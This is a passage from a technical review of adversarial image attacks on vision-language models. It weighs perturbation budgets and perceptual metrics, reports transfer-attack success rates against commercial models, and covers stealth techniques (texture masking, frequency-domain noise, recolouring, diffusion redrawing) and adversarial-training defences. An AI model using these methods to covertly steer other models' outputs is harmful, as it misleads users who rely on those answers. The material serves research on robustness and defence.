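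To show that an altered image can be close to the original without looking like it, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people online to label small pictures of digits or objects. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial versions, and a third saw versions designed to mislead people as well as the model, at the same distance from the originals. The researchers reasoned that if separate groups name different things, the images can't look alike. A few well-placed pixels can close a gap or erase a stroke in a digit, and when the researchers changed only about 4% of the pixels, people gave the correct digit just 3% of the time.

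If an image can be far from the original and still look the same to people, attackers who stay within a distance budget miss some stealthy changes, and developers who train a model only against small perturbations leave it open to rotations. Such training can also teach a model to keep calling a digit a 3 after it has become an 8, if a small change is enough to alter what people see.

The digit study used ℓ0, which counts changed pixels but not how much each one changes, so a pixel can go from black to white. Sharif and colleagues ran similar studies for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and concluded that the commonly used thresholds don't guarantee similarity. All their images were thumbnails, where a small change can remove much of the content. Making people see a cat instead of a dog would be much harder in a full-size photograph at ε = 8. For such photographs, the objection is stronger against the claim that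 people won't notice any change than against the claim that they'll still see a dog. Sharif and colleagues also stressed that they weren't saying the changes in earlier adversarial images were visible, only that the perturbation budgets allow visible changes.

Most researchers who use norms accept that they measure perceptual similarity poorly, but use them anyway. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) does so in the hope that results from this simple setting will later help with more realistic ones. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow calls norms "convenient to implement and to study mathematically", but shows that images of two different digits can be closer in ℓ2 distance than a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

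Norms make attacks comparable, because two attacks with a budget of 8 have the same limit regardless of screen or viewer. They also allow certification, a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change a model's answer for a given image. An ℓ∞ budget confines each value to a known interval, so software can calculate how much the output could change within those intervals. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead uses a limit on LPIPS, which permits a set of images with a far more complicated shape.

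Both advantages are good reasons to use a budget when testing attacks against defences, but they don't justify calling a change imperceptible just because ε was 8. A certified model may also fail when someone shifts the picture by a pixel.

### What the scores look like for attacks on VLMs

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) reported such scores with more care in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They used a budget of 8 to change how confident a VLM appeared without changing its answer, and compared the visual change with that from two harmless edits: saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG, and cropping two pixels and resizing it.

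| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS (lower is closer) | Mean SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at ε = 8 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's LPIPS score is about eleven times the JPEG's and slightly lower than the crop's. The crop causes by far the largest change in SSIM, as expected from a measure that penalises small shifts. But neither score shows that the attack is harder to see than the crop. People may well notice the attack more easily, because a perturbation can add grain to a smooth wall, while a two-pixel crop moves the content slightly and softens it a little.

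LPIPS scores also varied widely between images. The mean ranged from 0.051 to 0.080 across twelve combinations of model and question set, but the worst single image scored 0.385, more than five times the overall mean. Khanmohammadi and colleagues write that the change is perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images and "make no claim of invisibility". This is a fair reading of their results and is more cautious than much of the literature.

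Part of this spread probably comes from the pictures themselves. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, who hid chosen objects from VLMs, noticed that their perturbations were easier to see in flat regions than in highly textured ones. They based this on inspecting example images, which is weaker evidence than a viewing test, but it is what we would expect from masking. They concluded that the right perturbation budget depends on the region. If a single ε is used for the whole picture, a value low enough to hide changes in the sky will be lower than necessary for the grass.

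They also tried their attack on BLIP-2, an open VLM, with different limits. At ε = 20, the images had a mean SSIM of 0.938 and a mean LPIPS of 0.039. At ε = 51, the scores worsened to 0.804 and 0.175. With no limit, they improved to 0.893 and 0.097, so a looser limit didn't always mean a more visible change by these measures. The researchers attributed this to texture, but the attack also stops as soon as the model no longer detects the object, so the runs may have ended at different points.

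Comparing papers by budget is even riskier. At ε = 20, these images had a lower LPIPS than those of Khanmohammadi and colleagues at ε = 8. The attacks, models and pictures all differed, so we can't conclude that the changes made under the larger budget were less visible. But a budget only limits how much an attack may change an image, and attacks differ in how much of that budget they use and where.

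### Checking the metrics against people's ratings

Fazlija and colleagues compared automatic scores with people's ratings for six unrestricted attacks. Three recolour images, and three use diffusion models, which generate images.

To rank whole attacks, the researchers combined eight measures, several of which compare the altered images as a group with real photographs as a group. The result was nearly the reverse of people's ranking. It put NCF first, an attack whose images people found the least convincing. NCF also had by far the best Fréchet distance, a widely used measure of how much two sets of images differ, at 147 compared with 1,865 for AdvPP, whose images people rated most real.

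Part of that gap may come from the different numbers of images. The Fréchet distance tends to be larger for smaller sets, and NCF produced about 2,700 successful images while AdvPP produced about 240. NCF may therefore have scored better partly because it fooled the model more often, which would be another reason not to use the distance as a score for stealth.

The researchers also tested 15 measures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, that compare each altered image with its original. For each attack, they calculated the rank correlation between each measure's scores and people's average ratings of the images. A value of 1 means the two put the images in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

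| Attack | Type | Best of the 15 measures | Its correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Recolouring | TOPIQ | 0.46 | 0.07 (SSIM) |
| cAdv | Recolouring | PieAPP | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| NCF | Recolouring | PSNR | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | TOPIQ | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | TOPIQ | 0.10 | −0.16 |
| ACA | Diffusion | TOPIQ | 0.14 | 0.04 |

TOPIQ, a neural network that rates image quality, did best overall, but its correlation with people's ratings was −0.06 for cAdv. The highest correlation for cAdv was only 0.17, from PieAPP, another trained network. SSIM did worst on SemAdv, which shifts the colours of the whole picture and leaves its structure intact. Fazlija and colleagues concluded that none of the 15 measures can reliably replace people's ratings.

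The correlations probably understate how well the measures work, because some of the ratings were noisy. Sixty-one people rated 50 NCF images each, but those ratings were spread over 1,839 pictures, so each picture had fewer than two on average, too few for any measure to match closely. AdvPP's pictures had about ten ratings each, and the best correlation there was still only 0.10, so noise can't fully explain the weak correlations.

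The measures also compared each altered image with its original, which participants didn't see beside it. A convincing recolouring should therefore score badly on the measures but well with people. The low correlations are strong evidence against using these scores to claim that an image looks natural. They are weaker evidence about whether the scores can predict what people notice when they see both images side by side, especially for the small perturbations of a norm-bounded attack, which weren't among the six.

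## How much success an attacker gives up for a smaller change

A smaller perturbation budget usually makes an alteration harder to see, but it also tends to make the attack less likely to succeed. How much less likely depends mostly on whether the attacker has the target model's weights. An attacker who has them can often control the model's answer even at ε = 1, while one who has to compute the change on other models usually needs ε = 8 or 16 and may still fail.

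### With access to the model

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open VLM with 9 billion parameters, by computing gradients through the whole model. They counted a targeted attack as a success only if the model's caption contained their exact chosen sentence. With "Please reset your password", they succeeded on 52% of photographs at ε = 1 and on all of them at ε = 4. They succeeded less often with a longer sentence about the side effects of a vaccination, on 4% of photographs at ε = 1 and 84% at ε = 4.

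All these attacks ran for 500 steps because the researchers didn't have the resources to run more. In a smaller test at ε = 1, the success rate rose from 12% after 100 steps to 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. An attacker can at least partly make up for a small ε by running the attack longer.

Success also rose when the attacker could alter more pixels. OpenFlamingo accepts example images along with the main image it has to describe. With four examples in the prompt, the password attack at ε = 1 succeeded 53% of the time when the attacker changed only the main image, and 86% when the attacker changed the examples too. No single pixel value changed by more than before, so this increase is what we would expect if many small changes add up.

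Untargeted attacks were again easier. Captions are often scored with CIDEr, which measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with captions that people wrote. The worst score is 0, and good captions can score above 100. OpenFlamingo's captions scored 84 on clean photographs, 9.6 at ε = 1 and 1.7 at ε = 4. The score at ε = 4 is lower than that of correct captions shuffled among the photographs, which is about 3.

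Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, first tried ordinary PGD on LLaVA and couldn't make it produce exact sentences. They blamed this partly on the abruptness of the projection. Their solution was to write each pixel value as

x′ = x_low + σ(z) · (x_high − x_low)

where x_low and x_high are the lowest and highest values that the budget allows, and σ is a smooth function that runs from 0 to 1. The attacker searches over z, which can take any value, and x′ always stays within the budget. With this change and an optimiser that also uses past gradients, they made four open models produce chosen sentences about 90% of the time.

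They also tested images meant to make a model do a different task from the one the user requested. In one set of these tests, average success across the four models was 85% at ε = 4, 87% at ε = 8 and 91% at ε = 16, so quadrupling ε added only 6 points. But the judge, a language model, also counted 37% of the answers to clean images as successes, so the attack itself added only about 49 points at ε = 4.

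Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) got a similar result in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Their targeted attacks of 10,000 steps on LLaVA-1.5 with its ordinary image encoder succeeded close to 100% of the time at both ε = 4 and ε = 8. Zini and colleagues had much less success with targeted attacks at a budget of about 13. One likely reason is that they attacked only the encoder, so their search didn't use the language model's output.

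### Why transfer attacks need a larger budget

A transfer attack wastes part of its budget on quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. The earlier weighted-sum example gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose the surrogate multiplies the pixel values by weights w and the target by weights v, all of size 0.01. The attacker knows only w and moves each value by ε in the direction that suits its sign. Where w and v have the same sign, the change also helps against the target, and where the signs differ, it hurts. If the signs agree for a fraction p of the values, the target's score moves by

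(2p − 1) × (the shift that an attacker who knew v could achieve)

The transfer attack is as effective as a white-box attack when p = 1, and a tenth as effective when p = 0.55. With p = 0.55 and ε = 8, it would move the target's score by about 4.7 instead of 47. An attacker with access to the target could get the same 4.7 with ε = 0.8. Changes in random directions at ε = 8 would typically move the score by only 0.12, so even slight agreement between two models is useful to an attacker.

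Real encoders also differ in how much they share, though they aren't weighted sums. In their 2026 paper on the attack M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues (a different Zhao from AttackVLM's lead author) computed changes on one encoder and scored how well they carried over to others. Changes made on a version of CLIP, a widely used family of encoders that learn from images and their captions, scored 0.53 on another CLIP model that cuts images into patches of the same size. They scored 0.37 and 0.27 on two CLIP models with larger patches, and 0.13 on a large encoder from DINOv2, a family that learns from images alone. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a commercial model uses can't tell how well the changes will carry over to it.

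### Success at three budgets

M-Attack and its successor M-Attack-V2 are transfer attacks designed to make a model describe a chosen target picture instead of the photograph it receives. Zhao and colleagues tested both at three perturbation budgets on five commercial models: three from OpenAI, xAI's Grok 4.7, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Target model | Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
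| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack | 4% | 23% | 40% |
| | M-Attack-V2 | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | M-Attack | 8% | 18% | 40% |
| | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | M-Attack | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| | M-Attack-V2 | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | M-Attack | 24% | 75% | 95% |
| | M-Attack-V2 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | M-Attack | 9% | 47% | 88% |
| | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 69% | 94% |

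With M-Attack-V2, halving the budget from 16 to 8 lowers the attack's success rate by between 2 points (on Grok) and 25 points (on Gemini), a fairly small loss for a less visible change. Halving it again to 4 lowers the rate by another 30 to 49 points, which removes most of the remaining success on every model except Grok.

With the same budget, an attack can also succeed more often on some models than on others. At ε = 8, M-Attack-V2 succeeded about twice as often on Grok as on the three OpenAI models. The experiment doesn't show why, but OpenAI's models may use encoders that have less in common with the CLIP surrogates, or OpenAI may have trained them to resist such changes. Newer models aren't always harder to fool. At ε = 16, success fell from 100% on GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting to about 60% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different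 language models judged the older and newer targets, so these comparisons are rough.

### What the percentages rest on

Each percentage in the table comes from 100 pairs of a photograph and a target picture, so a result of 68% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at ε = 16 is too small to mean much. The drop in success from ε = 8 to ε = 4 is too large and too consistent to be chance.

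M-Attack-V2's success rate at ε = 16 varies across Zhao and colleagues' experiments. On GPT-6 Astra, it is 68% in the budget experiment, 60% in the main comparison and 53% in a test on 1,000 pairs. On GPT-6 Luna, the corresponding figures are 58%, 76% and 61%. The 1,000-pair results are the most reliable, with a margin of error of about 3 points, but that test covered only ε = 16. The budget experiment is better evidence of how success changes with ε than of the exact success rate at each value.

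The success rate also depends on the judging rule. GPT-6.1 Sol, itself one of the attacked models, scored how well each answer matched the target picture, and the threshold for success was fairly low, at 0.3. The weakest attack, AttackVLM, had a success rate of 0% to 3% at every budget, so the judge rarely counted an ineffective attack as a success. This makes the rates easier to interpret than those of Wang and colleagues, whose judge often counted clean images as successes.

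Zhao and colleagues also checked whether answers contained keywords that people had written for the target pictures. This gives a stricter standard:

| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge counts it as a success | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| Answer has at least half the keywords | 20% | 36% | 56% |
| Answer has all the keywords | 4% | 13% | 21% |

Getting all the keywords into the model's answer at ε = 16 was about as hard as getting half of them in at ε = 4. An attacker who only needs the answer to roughly match the target can therefore make a much smaller change to the image than one who needs every detail to match.

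Changing a model's answer can be much easier than making it say a chosen phrase. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tried to make four open models include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in their answers. They altered seven test images at ε = 16 and collected 6,615 pairs of answers to the clean and altered versions. The answers differed in 66.4% of the pairs, but only 0.756% contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and only two pairs contained the phrase itself or something very close to it.

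The 66.4% averages BLIP-2, which accounted for a third of the pairs and never changed its answer, with other models that almost always did. The measure also compared strings of text, so it could count harmless rewording as a change. A language-model judge found a substantial change in 46.6% of pairs. Liu and Lao's results show that how often the answer changes is a poor guide to how often an attacker gets a particular answer. They don't show that inserting a phrase is generally this hard, because Liu and Lao combined two earlier attacks in a way that loses part of the intended message.

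### Better attacks at the same budget

Researchers have made transfer attacks much more successful without raising the perturbation budget. Zhao and colleagues ran several of these attacks at ε = 16 on the same image pairs.

| Attack | Main idea | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | Match the target picture's embedding on one encoder | 0–2% | 1–2% | 1–5% |
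| SSA-CWA | Use several surrogates and look for changes that keep working under small variations | 11% | 17% | 26% |
| AnyAttack | Train a network on many images to generate the changes | 28% | 31% | 49% |
| M-Attack | Match random crops of the photograph and the target picture | 40% | 85% | 95% |
| FOA-Attack | Also match the vectors of individual patches | 44% | 87% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Average over many crops and use extra target pictures | 60% | 97% | 98% |

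The team that developed M-Attack-V2 ran the comparison, and the other attacks might have done better if their own designers had run them. Still, the differences between the attacks are far larger than careless settings are likely to explain, and M-Attack-V2 also came first on all five models in the test with 1,000 pairs.

M-Attack uses crops because an attack that matches whole images can rely on details that only one surrogate encoder responds to. At each step, it takes a random crop from the photograph and another from the target picture, then changes the photograph so that the two crops have similar embeddings. A change that works for many crops and several surrogate encoders is more likely to work on an unknown model.

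Zhao and colleagues found that this process is inefficient because the gradients from two crops of the photograph pointed in almost unrelated directions, even when the crops overlapped heavily. The encoder's grid of patches is fixed, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch. The attack therefore kept pushing pixels one way and then another.

M-Attack-V2 computes the gradient for several crops at each step and averages them. We can write the gradient for crop k as

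gₖ = μ + ξₖ

where μ is the direction that all crops share and ξₖ is specific to one crop. If σ² is the variance of a single gradient, K is the number of crops and ρ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + (K − 1)/K · ρσ²

Averaging over ten uncorrelated crops cuts the variance to a tenth and keeps the shared direction at full strength. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance falls only to 0.19 of its original value, and adding more crops would help less. In the experiments, the similarity between gradients at successive steps rose from almost zero to about 0.2.

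M-Attack-V2 also keeps the target picture mostly whole, because a random crop of a picture of a dog on a beach may contain only sand, which gives the search the wrong goal for that step. It adds two other pictures with similar content. Finally, it uses surrogates with three different patch sizes, since changes carry over poorly between encoders that divide images differently.

M-Attack-V2 at ε = 8 succeeded more often than M-Attack at ε = 16 on four of the five models in the budget experiment, and twice as often on GPT-6 Luna. The exception was Gemini, where M-Attack-V2 succeeded 69% of the time and M-Attack 88%.

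M-Attack-V2 may do better than M-Attack at equal budgets partly because it uses more of the budget. At ε = 16, it changed pixel values by 9.9 steps on average, compared with 7.9 for M-Attack. But at ε = 8, it changed them by only 5.9 steps and still had more success on those four models than M-Attack did at ε = 16. SSA-CWA changed them by 15.3 steps on average at ε = 16, nearly the maximum, and had far less success than either. Small viewing studies in the same paper suggest that SSA-CWA's images are easier to spot than M-Attack-V2's.

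The choice of surrogates also affects how often an attack succeeds at a given ε. Adding a small open VLM and a DINOv2 encoder to the CLIP surrogates raised success at ε = 16 from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. As more companies release strong open models, attackers will have more surrogates to choose from.

The risk at a given ε depends on the attack. At ε = 8, SSA-CWA succeeded on Grok 4.7 only 7% of the time, while M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time. Someone who had tested Grok with SSA-CWA, the older attack, could have concluded that it was fairly safe from changes of that size. A low success rate at a small ε doesn't rule out a better attack that succeeds much more often at the same ε.

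### Encoders that withstand larger changes

Developers can push the curve the other way with adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that an attack has altered. Formally, they look for parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where L is the loss on an image. For every training image, an attack such as PGD searches for the most harmful change within the budget, and training then adjusts the model to handle it.

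For VLMs, researchers have mostly applied this to the image encoder. FARE, the method behind the Robust CLIP encoders, trains an encoder to give an altered image nearly the same vectors that the original CLIP gives the clean image. Sim-CLIP is similar. Because the vectors stay close to CLIP's, a developer can swap the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the language model.

Malik and colleagues argue that this convenience limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead trained LLaVA around AdvXLCLIP encoders, which had been trained from the start on attacked images and their captions at very large scale. They compared the encoders under white-box attacks, using average scores on two captioning tests (CIDEr) and four question-answering tests (accuracy). The stronger attack, in the last column of each group, tries several correct answers as starting points and applies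 extra effort to images that are harder to attack.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 8, stronger attack | Answers, clean | ε = 8, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

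LLaVA wrote much better captions with FARE at ε = 8 than with ordinary CLIP at ε = 4, so doubling the attack budget didn't make up for the hardened encoder. FARE partly resisted targeted attacks at ε = 4 but mostly failed at ε = 8, while AdvXLCLIP-L largely blocked them at both budgets. An attacker would probably need a larger, more visible change to control the answers of a model that uses AdvXLCLIP-L.

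The strength of the attack also matters a lot when researchers test a defence. At the same budget of 8, the stronger attack cut FARE's caption score from 39.0 to 13.0. A developer who used only the weaker attack would have overestimated the protection.

This protection makes models somewhat less accurate on clean images. FARE lowered the caption score by about 13% and answer accuracy by 6 points. The loss was largest for questions about text in images, where accuracy fell from 42.9% with ordinary CLIP to 31.0% with FARE and 24.9% with Sim-CLIP. Reading small print depends on fine detail, and training an encoder to respond less to small changes may also make it respond less to some of that detail.

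AdvXLCLIP-L lost much less, scoring 39.0% on the same questions. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, reached 42.3% and captioned one of the two collections slightly better than ordinary CLIP did. However, it is bigger than the CLIP encoder in the comparison, so its size may hide part of the loss. This approach also requires a lot of computation, because developers have to train the encoder on attacked images at a very large scale and then build the VLM around it.

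Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the rest of LLaVA. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, this raised accuracy under the stronger attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 51.9% to 49.4%. With ordinary CLIP, the caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still scored zero under the stronger attack. Training the language model apparently can't compensate for an encoder whose vectors an attacker can move almost at will.

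*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains CLIP on attacked web images together with their captions, which resembles how CLIP first learned. Even after this training, a strong attack at ε = 1, the smallest possible limit on the change, removed about two-fifths of the correct answers from one of the resulting encoders. Its accuracy, averaged over 14 collections of images, fell from 56.1% on clean images to 33.6% under attack.

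*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on difficult natural variation instead of computed perturbations, and found that Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Making a model resistant to small pixel changes therefore doesn't necessarily make it resistant to unusual photographs, and may make it less so.

Some researchers are trying to get the robustness of adversarial training without retraining the whole encoder. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) finds that attention patterns in adversarially trained models depend less on the particular image. Its method, R-Adapt, imitates this pattern in the encoder's first block. The paper reports a much smaller drop in performance on clean images than with standard adversarial training, and extends the method to LLaVA.

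## Making larger changes look natural

A small perturbation may not be enough when attackers lack access to the target model or its developer has hardened the image encoder, but they can try to make a larger change look natural. Some hide noise in busy parts of the picture, search for changes that a perceptual metric rates as small, or alter only certain levels of detail. Others recolour things, have an image generator redraw the picture, or add lettering that suits the scene.

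A picture with hidden noise should look just like the original, but a recoloured or redrawn picture only has to pass for a photograph when people see it without the original beside it.

### Noise where texture hides it

An ordinary attack changes a clear sky as much as it changes grass. Göpfert and colleagues showed that this isn't necessary. The classifiers they attacked respond more to how strongly a feature appears than to exactly where it appears, so an attacker can leave parts of the picture alone and still succeed. They gave each pixel its own strength, E, between 0 and 1, so that each step of the attack becomes

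x ← x − α · E · sign(∇L(x))

where α is the step size and L is the loss for the label the attacker wants. Pixels with E = 0 never change.

An attacker who changes fewer pixels has to change each one more. In one demonstration with random strength maps, Göpfert and colleagues lowered the average of E from 0.43 to 0.14 and then to 0.04. The attack needed 14, 17 and 86 steps, respectively, to make the classifier more than 99% certain that the picture showed a slug. A few heavily altered pixels in a smooth area may stand out more than faint noise across the whole picture.

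The researchers therefore chose the pixels by local entropy, a measure of how varied the surroundings of a pixel are. For each pixel, software takes a small neighbourhood in greyscale, works out the share p of its pixels at each brightness level, and computes

S = −Σ p · log p

A neighbourhood with a single brightness has an entropy of 0, and one with 16 equally common brightness levels has an entropy of 4 bits. Busy areas have high entropy, and masking makes added noise hard to see there. Göpfert and colleagues considered hiding the changes where viewers are unlikely to look, but what interests a viewer depends on what the picture means, which is hard to compute.

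In the viewing study with 35 people, one attack could change only pixels with an entropy above 4.2. People called its pictures identical to the originals more than half the time, compared with less than half the time for the ordinary attack. The gap was very large, at about 2.3 standard deviations. Both attacks ran until the classifier was 99% certain of the wrong label, so the ordinary attack didn't look worse as a result of fooling the classifier more thoroughly. But the study didn't hold either attack to a tight budget such as ε = 8, so we can't tell how much hiding changes in texture would help at that level.

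The method still leaves faint traces around strong edges, perhaps partly because an edge can raise the entropy of the area around it. A neighbourhood that is half dark roof and half bright sky can have one bit more entropy than the average of the roof and sky measured separately, which may be enough for the method to add noise to the plain sky beside the roof. Göpfert and colleagues suggest that better processing of the entropy map could reduce these traces.

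*MASAN* presents an attack on VLMs that also concentrates the change, but it uses gradients to find the pixels that most influence the model and strengthens the perturbation there. On VLMs including BLIP-2, LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4, it reports 5% more success on average than the best earlier methods, with a perturbation 30% smaller. A smaller perturbation is usually harder to notice, but people won't necessarily overlook changes to the pixels that matter most to a model. For example, a change to an influential pixel in the middle of a blank wall may be easy to see.

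Two attacks from 2026 also approach stealth by choosing where to change the image. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that an ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. An attack wastes effort if it changes regions with little influence, or keeps changing a region whose influence it has already used up. The method therefore selects which regions to change and in what order, but it keeps the ordinary pixel limit and doesn't account for where people would notice a change.

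*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) considers attackers who see only the model's final answer. The attack alters at most four small patches, with a budget of 16 in most experiments, and leaves the rest of the picture untouched. The paper accepts that the patches may be noticeable up close, but argues that noise across the whole picture disturbs it more. That may be true for someone who glances at the picture, but someone checking it needs to find only one patch. A square of noise on a plain surface may be easier to find than the same noise spread everywhere, because the square has a border.

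### Limiting the visible difference

An attacker can also replace the pixel limit with an estimate of how different two pictures look. The search then tries to

minimise D(x, x + δ) + λ · L(x + δ)

where D is the estimated visible difference, L is the attack's loss, and λ sets how much the attacker values success over stealth. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) used the colour-difference formula CIEDE2000 for D. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* uses LPIPS, the distance between network features, as a limit that the attack may not exceed.

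With CIEDE2000, the attacker can change vivid colours more than greys, because people distinguish vivid colours less finely. The formula divides a difference in chroma, or vividness, by 1 + 0.045C, where C is the average chroma of the two colours. The divisor is 4.6 for a vivid red with a chroma of 80 and about 1 for grey, so the attack can change the chroma of a red coat about four and a half times as much as that of a grey wall for the same penalty. These changes may be large in RGB values but hard to see. An LPIPS limit allows other kinds of change, such as moving an edge slightly or replacing a patch of gravel with similar gravel.

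Fazlija and colleagues consider perceptual limits more promising than ordinary norms, but note that any limit restricts how effective an attack can be. As with LPIPS, the larger problem is that an attack that minimises a metric also exploits the metric's mistakes. An attack that minimises CIEDE2000, for example, may favour fine grey speckle over blue speckle that people would find harder to see.

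### Changing only certain levels of detail

A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of striped patterns, from very broad to very fine. Broad patterns carry the lighting and overall shapes, and fine ones carry texture and sharp edges. An attacker can alter some of these patterns and turn the result back into a picture:

x′ = F⁻¹( F(x) + Δ )

Here F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ reverses it, and Δ is noise added only to the chosen patterns. This approach relies on people's poor sensitivity to very fine detail.

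Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, tested this on five open VLMs from the Qwen and BLIP-2 families. They altered the finest 15% of the frequency range to change how real a picture seemed to a model, and a narrow band in the middle to change captions. They left the broadest patterns alone because changes there were visible.

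Even the middle band is fairly fine. Its stripes are between one and a half and two pixels wide, depending on how one defines the top of the range. On the desktop monitor described earlier, that is 10 to 15 cycles per degree, well above the 3 to 5 that people see best.

The attack doesn't need the model's weights. It tries several random versions of Δ, shows each altered picture to the model, keeps the one that moves the answer furthest in the desired direction, and repeats this up to five times. The researchers asked the models to rate how real a picture looked on a scale from 0 to 10.

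| Pictures shown to Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | Average rating, before → after | Share rated above 5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated outdoor scenes | 6.5 → 7.2 | 96% → 99% |
| Generated fantasy scenes | 2.4 → 3.0 | 15% → 21% |
| Photographs from COCO, a standard collection | 9.2 → 8.5 | 92% → 91% |
| Tiny photographs from CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) | 6.3 → 5.6 | 89% → 72% |

The model was already poor at this task, since it rated nearly all the generated outdoor scenes as real before the attack. The attack mostly shifted the model's ratings and rarely changed whether it judged an ordinary photograph to be real. Larger models weren't safer, as the attack moved the average rating by about 1.1 points for the larger BLIP-2 model and about 0.2 for the smaller one.

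Vice and colleagues aimed for a distance of 0.5 between the old and new captions in CLIP's embedding space. But with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the distance averaged between 0.05 and 0.26, depending on the image collection. Captions of COCO photographs became about 35 characters shorter on average, though the change varied widely. The method may be useful to attackers who want vaguer captions, but these experiments don't show that it can produce a particular false description.

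Vice and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible and support this with crops enlarged to 600%. Enlargement is a sensible check for such fine patterns, but a few crops can't replace a test with human viewers. Altering one striped pattern also changes the whole picture, including the sky, where no texture hides the change. Because blurring, shrinking and JPEG compression remove fine detail, they may also remove much of the attack.

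### Recolouring things that could be another colour

Viewers have firm expectations about the colour of skin and sky, but a wall or a sofa can be almost any colour. Recolouring attacks exploit this by making colour changes that are large enough to see but look natural to viewers who don't know the original colour.

Fazlija and colleagues compared three such attacks, which differ in how much they take account of what the picture shows:

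- SemAdv (short for SemanticAdv, a name that another attack also uses) shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture and keeps the "value" of each pixel, which is the largest of its red, green and blue numbers.
- cAdv feeds colour hints to a network that colours pictures, and adjusts the hints until the classifier makes a mistake.
- Natural Color Fool (NCF) divides the picture into segments, such as wall, floor and person, and gives each one colours that are realistic for that kind of thing in a large collection of labelled scenes.

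SemAdv preserves each pixel's value, but not the amount of light it emits. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 255, but on a standard screen yellow emits about 13 times as much light. A large hue shift can therefore make bright things dark. The same shift also applies to the whole picture, so one that looks natural on a wall may turn a face green.

The researchers attacked a classifier trained to withstand perturbations of up to ε = 4. SemAdv changed its answer for 14% of 2,966 photographs, cAdv for 31% and NCF for 92%. NCF often laid strong colour over the whole picture, cAdv left distinct patches of colour, and SemAdv tended to add a subtler greyish tint. NCF's colours are plausible for each kind of object, but they can look wrong together, as in a room where everything is red.

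The examples in the papers that introduced these attacks look less extreme. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the attacks' designers may have chosen examples that looked good, or that fooling the hardened classifier required bigger changes. If the latter is true, recolouring might look better against an ordinary model. In Fazlija and colleagues' large test with people, however, none of the three attacks came close to passing for unedited photographs.

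Recolouring is also less useful against a VLM than against a classifier. If an attacker recolours a car blue and the VLM calls it blue, the VLM is right, so the attack succeeds only if the VLM gets something else wrong.

### Redrawing the picture with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from pictures. It generates an image by starting with noise and removing it over many steps. Many diffusion models work on a latent, a compressed version of the image, and a small change to the latent alters shapes, textures or lighting instead of isolated pixels. Because the model has learned from a huge number of pictures, it tends to produce the altered version with realistic texture. The attacker relies on viewers accepting images that look like photographs.

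Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks of this kind on the same hardened classifier. DiffAttack adjusts the latent and uses the diffusion model's attention maps, which record how the parts of a picture relate to each other, to keep the layout in place. ACA searches among latents that should correspond to realistic pictures. AdvPP draws samples from a product of two probabilities:

p(x) ∝ p_wrong(x) · p_similar(x)

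The term p_wrong is high when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and p_similar is high when the picture keeps the meaning of the original. A picture is likely only if both are high.
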